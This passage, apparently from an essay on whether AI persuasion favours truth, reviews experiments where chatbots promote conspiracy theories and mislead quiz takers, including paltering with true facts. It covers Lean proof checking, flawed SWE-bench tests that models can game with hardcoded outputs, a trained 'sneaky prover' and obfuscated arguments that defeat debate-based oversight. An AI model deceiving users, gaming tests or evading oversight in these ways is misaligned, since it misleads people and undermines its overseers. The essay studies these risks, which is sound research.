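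Conversation also takes time. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes observed that a shortage of time for personal interaction severely limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can befriend every voter. AI companions and assistants could remove that limit for any persuader, whether or not the message is true. Readers would still have as little time as before, which favors claims that are quick to absorb.

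### What is easy to train

Barnes's main concern, which Finnveden also described, was that persuasion is easier to measure in training than correctness, since anyone can report being persuaded while checking an explanation takes an expert. Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with each participant reporting an opinion at the end.

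Barnes also gave reasons why persuasion might not become very strong. What people report right after a conversation may not last or affect what they do, and follow-up surveys take longer. Political campaigning seemed to have small effects, and evolution should have left humans fairly hard to manipulate. But these reasons don't make correct explanations any easier to check.

A better reply is that some truth-seeking tasks have training signals at least as good. A proof checker or a set of software tests can check an answer in moments, for far less than the $3.33 each of Barnes's conversations would cost. Such signals are available for mathematics and programming, and also for predictions with clear outcomes, though those take longer to check. One reader of Barnes's essay thought the gap was widest in philosophy, where hardly anyone can say what would make an argument correct. Many public disputes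 fall in between, because a machine could check some of the facts but not the conclusion.

### Which conditions matter most

Truth does best in these cases when people can check the claims, an informed opponent is present, and the judge can recognize a good reply. These conditions can partly replace one another. Milgrom's buyer needs no opponent, because she can verify what she is told and is suspicious when information is left out. The naive buyer doesn't need that suspicion if a rival has the same test results and a reason to show them. A group working on an algebra problem needs only one person to find the solution if the other members can recognize that it is correct.

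Of the things that help truth win, checking is the hardest to replace. An opponent protects the naive buyer only by showing her evidence she can verify. If nobody can verify anything, a second speaker adds another convincing story, and the judge is in the same position as Alexander reading Velikovsky and his critics.

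## Does AI persuasion work better for true claims than for false ones?

Someone chatting with an AI system usually has no informed opponent there to challenge its claims, and the system can make claims much faster than the person can check them. The Web of Lies test, which Finnveden relied on, suggested that truth might keep some advantage anyway. Phuong and colleagues published the test in 2024 as part of a set of dangerous capability evaluations. Later experiments have found a clear advantage for truth in some conditions and none in others.

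### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most detailed comparison comes from the conspiracy experiments already mentioned. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported three of them in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The revised paper, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth, for a total of 3,996 participants.

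The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. In the first experiment, the researchers used the version of GPT-4o without safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by just under 14 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by just over 12 when it argued against. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Standard GPT-4o gave nearly the same results in the second experiment, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent the chatbot from increasing belief in the theory.

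One person started 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The chatbot described classified documents and laboratory tests that had supposedly found barium and aluminum in the air. By the end, the person was 99% sure and wanted everyone to stand up to those in power.

The averages don't show that debunking produced large changes of mind more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 8% that far. Promotion more often produced small shifts, persuading many people that there might be something to the theory, whereas debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon it. If large changes of mind matter more for what people do, the averages understate the advantage of truth. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but it appeared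 again in the fourth experiment.

Corrections also worked well. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. But few people who are misled outside an experiment get a correction this close to ideal, made immediately by a system that has the whole earlier conversation to work from.

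Participants didn't seem to notice when a chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.1 out of 5 and the debunking one's 3.8, and they rated the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion. The revised paper's discussion repeats that people preferred the promoting chatbot, but its pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, reports higher ratings for the debunking one. The later experiments may have changed the overall result. Someone may also have reversed a sign, because the difference in trust is about 0.1 standard deviations in both analyses, but in opposite directions. Neither version suggests that users can tell from their impression of a chatbot whether it is honest.

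### True statements and false conclusions

The truth instruction in the third experiment reduced the promoting effect by about 7 points and had little effect on debunking. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory. In these conversations, it often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

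But the arguments also became weaker. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 of the 7 points lost, and refusals for the other 3. This split is uncertain because the chatbot may have refused mainly when the theory was hard to defend.

Most of the remaining effect probably came from paltering, which means misleading people with accurate statements. For example, NASA lost its original high-quality tapes of the first moonwalk, probably by erasing them for reuse. A chatbot could tell someone this and ask why an agency would destroy the record of its greatest achievement, without mentioning that television recordings of the same broadcast survive. The listener would then be more inclined to believe that the landing was a hoax.

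Costello and colleagues distinguish between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion. In their data, the two seem only loosely connected. Even when the chatbot was allowed to lie, most of what it said in favor of a theory was accurate. In the quarter of conversations promoting a theory that had the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not much less than the average for all such conversations. A checker that examined these conversations one sentence at a time would find few errors, so it would also have to look for what a well-informed person would have added.

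### Models that refuse to mislead

The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time, with their normal safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. Three readily promoted conspiracy theories. The table treats all the theories as false, which is nearly right.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | Truth advantage | Share of promoting claims that were false |
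|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | −6.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 9.2 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | −2.4 | 82% |

The differences between models are uncertain by several points in either direction. Across the three models, the average rise in belief was 20.1 points and the average fall was 20.3, so the two effects were nearly equal. Claude made the fewest false claims and was the most effective at raising belief, so making more false claims did not obviously help.

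The fourth model was GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to promote in only 21% of conversations. Only about 4% of its claims were false. Its very large truth advantage comes from how OpenAI trained it, not from listeners resisting falsehood. That training protects people who talk to GPT-5.2, but a propagandist can use one of the other three models.

### What people believe and what they would post

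The fourth experiment also measured whether people would spread what they had heard. To avoid having anyone post conspiracy theories, the researchers asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it.

On this measure, truth had a large advantage. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in favor of their theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The share who would post in favor rose by about 9 points after Claude or Grok promoted the theory and by 4 after Gemini did, but none of these increases was clearly larger than chance would produce. In conversations where the model followed instructions, debunking shifted what people would post about three times as much as promotion did.

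The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The difference appeared even among participants whose private belief had not moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. If real posting follows the same pattern, debunking chatbots could have an advantage online even when promoting chatbots are equally good at changing minds. That advantage wouldn't extend to private decisions, such as how to vote or whether to take a medicine.

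### How much the listener already knows

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that the truth advantage depends on how sure people are to begin with. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (certain). They then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which the researchers had assigned an answer to argue for and allowed to lie.

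Across four experiments, the AI disagreed with the participant in 677 conversations where its track record could not distort the comparison. It persuaded participants to switch in 81% of the conversations where it argued for the right answer and 71% of those where it argued for the wrong one.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Truth advantage |
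|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90 | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

People who were half sure were about equally easy to move in either direction. Those who were nearly certain resisted much more when they were right than when they were wrong, probably because confident people who are right often know something that conflicts with a false argument, while those who are wrong have less evidence against a true one.

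This also helps explain the equal effects in the conspiracy experiments. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, where 50 meant completely uncertain. These ratings all convert to a confidence below 50 on the scale used by Jones and colleagues, who would also predict hardly any truth advantage in that range. The results seem to differ mainly because the two sets of experiments tested people with different levels of prior conviction.

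True claims were also more persuasive than false ones only in conversation. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message that named an answer as correct, without arguing for it. False messages of this kind were at least as persuasive as true ones. In conversation, the AI conceded 8% of the time when it defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 conversations in which it defended a true one. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and the AI conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. That answer is easy to demonstrate, as are the answers to the algebra problems on which one correct member can persuade a whole group.

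Confidence is a poor safeguard in practice, though, because people were wrong in 45% of the cases where they were at least 90% confident. Those who said they had more expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. People often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer, so situations in which truth has little advantage are probably common.

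### Human persuaders

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues let some participants act as the adviser instead of GPT-5. In the final conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-5's 15-point gap could be due to chance, and so could the difference between that gap and the humans' 32-point gap. Humans did worst when they had to argue against an answer that they and their partner had both correctly chosen. Perhaps people find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. If so, truth has an advantage in ordinary conversation partly because people find lying awkward, a difficulty AI systems may not share.

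Another possible reason for the AI's truth advantage is that it argues better for whatever its training favors. The true answers were also the ones it would have given if asked directly. If so, the advantage would disappear or reverse on subjects where its training is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also compared AI with human persuaders, paying the humans for each success and the quiz takers for right answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Their score rose 12.2 points to 82.4% with a truthful Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell 15.1 points to 55.1% with a deceptive one. Human persuaders raised scores by 7.8 points when truthful and lowered them by 7.8 when deceptive. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss 17.5.

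People working alone already got 70% right, so they had much more room to get worse than to get better. Relative to that room, they resisted falsehood more than truth. Honest advice from Claude removed about 41% of the errors they would have made alone, while deceptive advice spoiled only 22% of their right answers. In overall accuracy, though, falsehood seems to have a slight advantage. With an even mix of honest and deceptive advice, people got about 69% right, no better than working alone.

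The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Following a truthful persuader should be the same as answering correctly, but people followed the truthful Claude 88.6% of the time and answered correctly 82.4% of the time. With the higher figure, Claude's effects would be about 18 points for right answers and 16 for wrong ones, so the two effects are close to equal whichever figure is used.

Some of what made Claude more persuasive than people would help both honest advisers and liars. Its messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for the humans' messages, and part of its lead seemed to come from words like "completely" and "definitely". In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, an AI that flattered the other person in its first message was more likely to succeed. These are only correlations, but an AI can use confident wording and flattery whether or not its claim is true.

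### Trusting an adviser that is always wrong

Even if people can't judge a single argument, they might learn over time which advisers to believe. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the AI right in all, half, or none of the first four conversations. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted the AI's answer.

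| Participant's situation | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, had learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, had not learned them | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, had learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, had not learned them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. The bad adviser's 10-point lead in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, people learned, but those who were unsure still followed an adviser most of the time, even after it had been wrong in every previous conversation.

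Participants who got no feedback still resisted false arguments more often than true ones. When the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But its bad arguments didn't make them trust it less afterward. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

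Jones and Bergen had earlier discussed the worry that people who often talk to AI systems might come to trust and defer to them. In the new experiments, trust started high and mostly stayed high unless feedback reduced it. People who noticed the adviser was often wrong couldn't tell why. Those who had seen it fail four times thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely.

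Liu's quiz takers did become more wary. Over ten questions, they followed Claude's wrong answers less often, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the rate for right answers hardly changed. After confidently rejecting one of Claude's false arguments, people followed its advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. This gap could mean only that skeptical people reject more arguments, but people who dealt with human persuaders showed no such difference. Being paid for right answers may have made these participants more alert, since the students in the other experiments were not.

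It is easy to give people feedback on quiz answers, but career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and some historical disputes will never be settled. An AI adviser can therefore keep its influence longest on questions where its errors are hardest to discover.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The issues were matters of opinion, so the experiments can't show whether people are easier to persuade of true conclusions than of false ones, but they do measure how the accuracy of a model's individual claims changes when developers try to make it more persuasive.

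The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. In general, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded. But the claims also became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

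Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the researchers weren't selecting for inaccuracy. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16%.

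The false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that produces 25 facts in a few minutes probably gets more of them wrong.

This differs from the conspiracy experiments, in which a ban on false claims weakened the case for the theories. There are two likely reasons. First, the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of lying. Second, permission to lie should matter most when few facts support a position. Plenty of facts support either side of a question like whether to raise taxes, but far fewer support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

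Whether a model is allowed to lie probably also affects how it misleads. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where persuaders were free to lie, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Being able to lie makes it largely unnecessary to mislead with true statements alone, so a developer who forbids false statements should expect some of the deception to take that form. Even so, the truth instruction in the conspiracy experiments reduced the total effect by more than half.

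The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. Developers who measure both can therefore choose methods that don't reduce one to increase the other, at least for claims that someone can check.

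## What can automatic proof and test checking guarantee?

An automatic proof checker is the strongest example of an asymmetric tool, at least for claims that fit its rules, because an argument's eloquence doesn't affect whether it passes.

### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists want a checking procedure to be both sound and complete. A checker is sound if it rejects every argument for a false claim, no matter who wrote the argument or how hard they tried. It is complete if anyone with a good argument for a true claim can get the checker to accept it. A checker needs both properties to be useful, because it could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A tool with both gives as much help as possible to people arguing for true claims, and none to people arguing for false ones.

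Soundness is a stricter standard than a low error rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates guarantees that hold against every strategy from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks. Suppose an AI system writes a thousand arguments for the same falsehood. A sound checker will reject them all, but a judge who catches 99% of false arguments will miss about ten, and the system can find out which ones and reuse them.

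### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions, the definitions and the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are therefore well suited to writing proofs, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce and they have to try again. The kernel is also small, which makes mistakes in it easier to find.

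*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple pair of statements about numbers a, b and c, where a > b and b > c. The true statement is that a > c. To prove it, one cites the general rule that if x > y and y > z, then x > z. Lean substitutes a, b and c for x, y and z, confirms that both conditions are among the assumptions, and accepts the proof because the result matches the statement.

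The false statement is that c is greater than a. Citing the same rule still gives a > c, not c > a, so Lean rejects the proof. No other proof would work either. If a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1, the assumptions are true but the statement is false, and Lean's rules derive only true statements from true ones.

When Lean rejects a proof, the conclusion may still be true. The author may have made a mistake in the proof, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements about numbers without a proof. Lean is complete only in the sense that it accepts any valid proof written out in full, so it doesn't help people who are right but have no proof.

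Authors can also leave a gap in a proof, marked with the word "sorry", or add their own axioms. Lean warns about the gap and can list every axiom a proof uses, but a reader has to check the list.

### Proofs too long to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. It has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second would take five months without sleep. Because Lean's kernel checks the proof, readers need to understand only the theorem's statement, which is short and involves just adding and multiplying whole numbers.

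The same approach works for software. Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 of the entry points the fuzz tests use and every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so developers could never test them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

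Claude proved that the programs finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their built-in checks. This doesn't prove that the libraries are correct, because a library could give wrong answers without causing any of these failures. The proofs also assume that a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system matches the real ones.

Engineers can reduce what they have to assume by proving properties of compiled code, the form that a machine runs. The libraries' proofs do this, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced the code, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Someone still has to trust the model of the processor.

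### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't establish whether the formal model matches the real system or whether the theorem is what people wanted to know. In their example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned a model that passed every check but was more or less the one printed in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

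A small change in wording can make a theorem trivial. "Someone in this room is at least as tall as everyone in it" means that the room has a tallest person. "For everyone in this room, someone is at least as tall" is true of any room, since each person is as tall as herself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows the same swap of "someone" and "everyone" in a Lean version of a standard theorem about continuous functions. The altered version is trivially true, but a reader could easily mistake it for the real theorem.

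Definitions can mislead too. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked an AI agent to translate into Lean a textbook statement about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each of their members. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's main library defines the inverse of these as zero to avoid treating them separately. The agent's translation was therefore false, although it looked right to anyone who didn't know the convention.

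The most serious problem for an asymmetric tool is a translator that turns false claims into provable ones. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to math problems and had a language model make a false version of each. They gave both versions to eight AI translators. One correct step went from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 45, and its false version went from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51. One translator, Kimina, translated the false version with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a theorem that Lean could verify.

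All four specially trained translators often did this, and the one that handled correct steps best generally did it most. Their developers had trained them to produce provable statements, which is a different aim from translating accurately. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less.

*LeanSide* (2026), which tested a system that checks students' written proofs, found a similar pattern. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Often it had repaired a student's small matrix error during translation. Such repairs are convenient for a student who wants to finish the proof, but they hide whether the original proof was right. If a translator turns one in ten false claims into provable ones, a dishonest user can get one in ten false claims accepted even by a checker that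 never makes a mistake.

Translation is improving quickly, at least for textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5.2 227 university-level statements to translate into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges rated only 57.7% as faithful to the original, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. Showing the agent Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of well-formed translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the faithfulness check.

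When two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did the translating, a GPT-5.2 judge accepted the translations of 83% of the statements. A closer review by other AI models attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to faulty translation. However, nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted, and nearly all the textbook statements were true, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these models translate false ones.

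One remedy is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model does this without seeing the original, and another compares the result with the original. People can also read the Lean statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. The company Succinct did this with its own cryptographic protocols, and its engineers report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the statements they had to trust was harder than getting the proofs. The work also exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where the company had claimed a slightly stronger kind of secrecy than one protocol provides.

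### What tests leave unchecked

Most software has tests but no proofs. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If a sorting program has to pass tests on three lists, a programmer could store the three sorted lists and write no sorting code. Honest programmers rarely do this, but a model strongly optimized to pass tests may find such shortcuts. So tests aren't sound, although they catch many mistakes.

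Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects that AI companies used widely to compare models. A solution passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that tests in an earlier version were often too specific, and engineers reviewed every problem in the new set to remove such faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many remained. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them.

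In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. OpenAI chose the audited problems because a model had trouble solving them, so the flaws are probably rarer in the rest. Even so, the audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.

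A pass could also be misleading because all the leading models that OpenAI examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. The tests might correctly show that such a solution works, but they can't show that the model could have found it without that training.

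### Training models to be checkable

Many arguments are too informal for Lean to check, but writers could still make them easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions to grade-school math problems that were easier to check. When they first trained a model only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to judge each one judged them less accurately and took longer.

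The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect ones it rated the same way. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

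Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors became fewer and subtler. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the method gives honest users clearer explanations but also produces a model skilled at deceiving people, which developers would have to keep private.

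The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, by about 60% to 80%, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easy to check. The solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, while a single model trained roughly as Kirchner's team had done was right on 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

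None of these verifiers is sound in the way Lean's kernel is. Kirchner and colleagues showed only that certain attacks took longer to succeed, and their training relied on problems with known answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model questions another, notes that a verifier near the limit of its own knowledge may accept bad arguments and reject good ones. The method worked well in chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep asking hard questions. On a subject that neither the verifier nor its user understands, clear writing may just make a false answer more persuasive.

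### Checkable claims in public argument

Few public disputes are about theorems, but many include parts that a program can check.

| Claim | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A family earning $60,000 would save $900 under a tax bill | The calculation, once someone has written the bill's rules as code | Whether the code matches the bill |
| Unemployment fell by a quarter | The arithmetic on the published figures | Whether the figures count the right people |
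| A new policing policy reduced crime | Whether the published data and code give the reported result | Whether something else caused the fall |
| A prison sentence was unjust | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises | Whether to accept the premises |

The first claim is almost entirely checkable, and the last is hardly checkable at all. For the claims in between, a checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain data or assumptions, but people often disagree about the data or assumptions themselves. For example, an economist could prove that a tax reform raises wages in a model economy, and her critics could accept the whole proof but deny that the model resembles their country.

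Vague claims are even harder. *LeanSide* found that the system sometimes turned students' ambiguous statements into stronger claims than they had meant. Someone checking the claim that immigration "strains public services" would have to choose which services to examine, over what period, and how much pressure counts as strain. Those choices could decide the result, and whoever made the claim could say afterward that they had meant something else.

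A checker also can't catch paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as the argument from the lost moon-landing tapes does. One reason to use debate is that an opponent might supply the missing facts. Researchers also hope debate can settle claims too large for anyone to check in full.

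## How does debate penalize lies, and can a tangled argument defeat it?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that no program can check and that are too large for a person to work through. One AI system looks for errors in another's argument, so a human judge has to examine only the point on which they disagree.

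### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. When they reach a set limit, a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Training makes each system more likely to repeat what won. After training, developers can use a system's opening answer without holding a debate.

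Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a lie gives the opponent an easy way to win, and both systems do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

Two of the rules are meant to help honesty. Neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if several others sound good. In competitive debate between people, a team loses credit for every point it leaves unanswered, which rewards whoever makes the most points. Under this rule, a debater who adds a weak point gives the opponent another chance to win.

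Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it's warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have forgotten about the passport and might not know it can be expedited, but debate could counter paltering because each debater has a reason to bring up what the other left out.

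### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to split her total, and says 97 are below 512 and 76 are above it. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After ten splits, her claim is about a single number, perhaps that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides 1,001 by 7, gets 143, and awards Bob the win.

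The judge has done some addition and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, her claim about every half Bob challenged would have been correct.

This example belongs to PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, although it may need an enormous amount of time. The memory needed grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, instead of doubling with each added character. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in this class, there is a fast judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer. A fast judge working alone can answer only questions she can solve quickly. With one adviser, she can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check once found.

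The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. The judge is a computer program that applies its rules without error, not a person who may be tired or prejudiced. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to solve every such problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that the result concerns which answers a debate can certify, not whether a model can learn to produce them.

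Under the same assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the question and debate she must inspect, which they call debate query complexity. Suppose a calculation consists of a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to learn which operation he means, then three more for its two inputs and its result, which is enough to tell who is right.

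A calculation with s operations requires at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so doubling its length adds one bit. The paper proves that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the question's length. It puts the number at about 20 for a million-bit question, but this is close to the minimum. If checking the debate takes a trillion operations, the formula gives 43. Both numbers are tiny, provided that Bob always knows where the error is.

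### An error that nobody can find

Bob often won't know. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had gotten at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help.

At first, the dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, so the researchers changed the rules. They let the honest debater respond to misleading combinations of true claims by moving the dispute to which answer the claims supported. They also introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguous statements. If the debaters are AI systems, the organizers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit later arguments.

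But dishonest debaters could also build arguments whose error they couldn't locate themselves. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination works against people who change their story, because it makes them either commit to the details or contradict themselves. With an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater can commit to every detail and answer every question consistently, and the honest debater still doesn't know which detail is wrong.

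Formal logic provides a recipe for building such an argument. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is wrong and the second counts as true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Neither debater knows which claim is wrong. Alice splits both claims in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. In a physics debate, she would choose statements that sound relevant.

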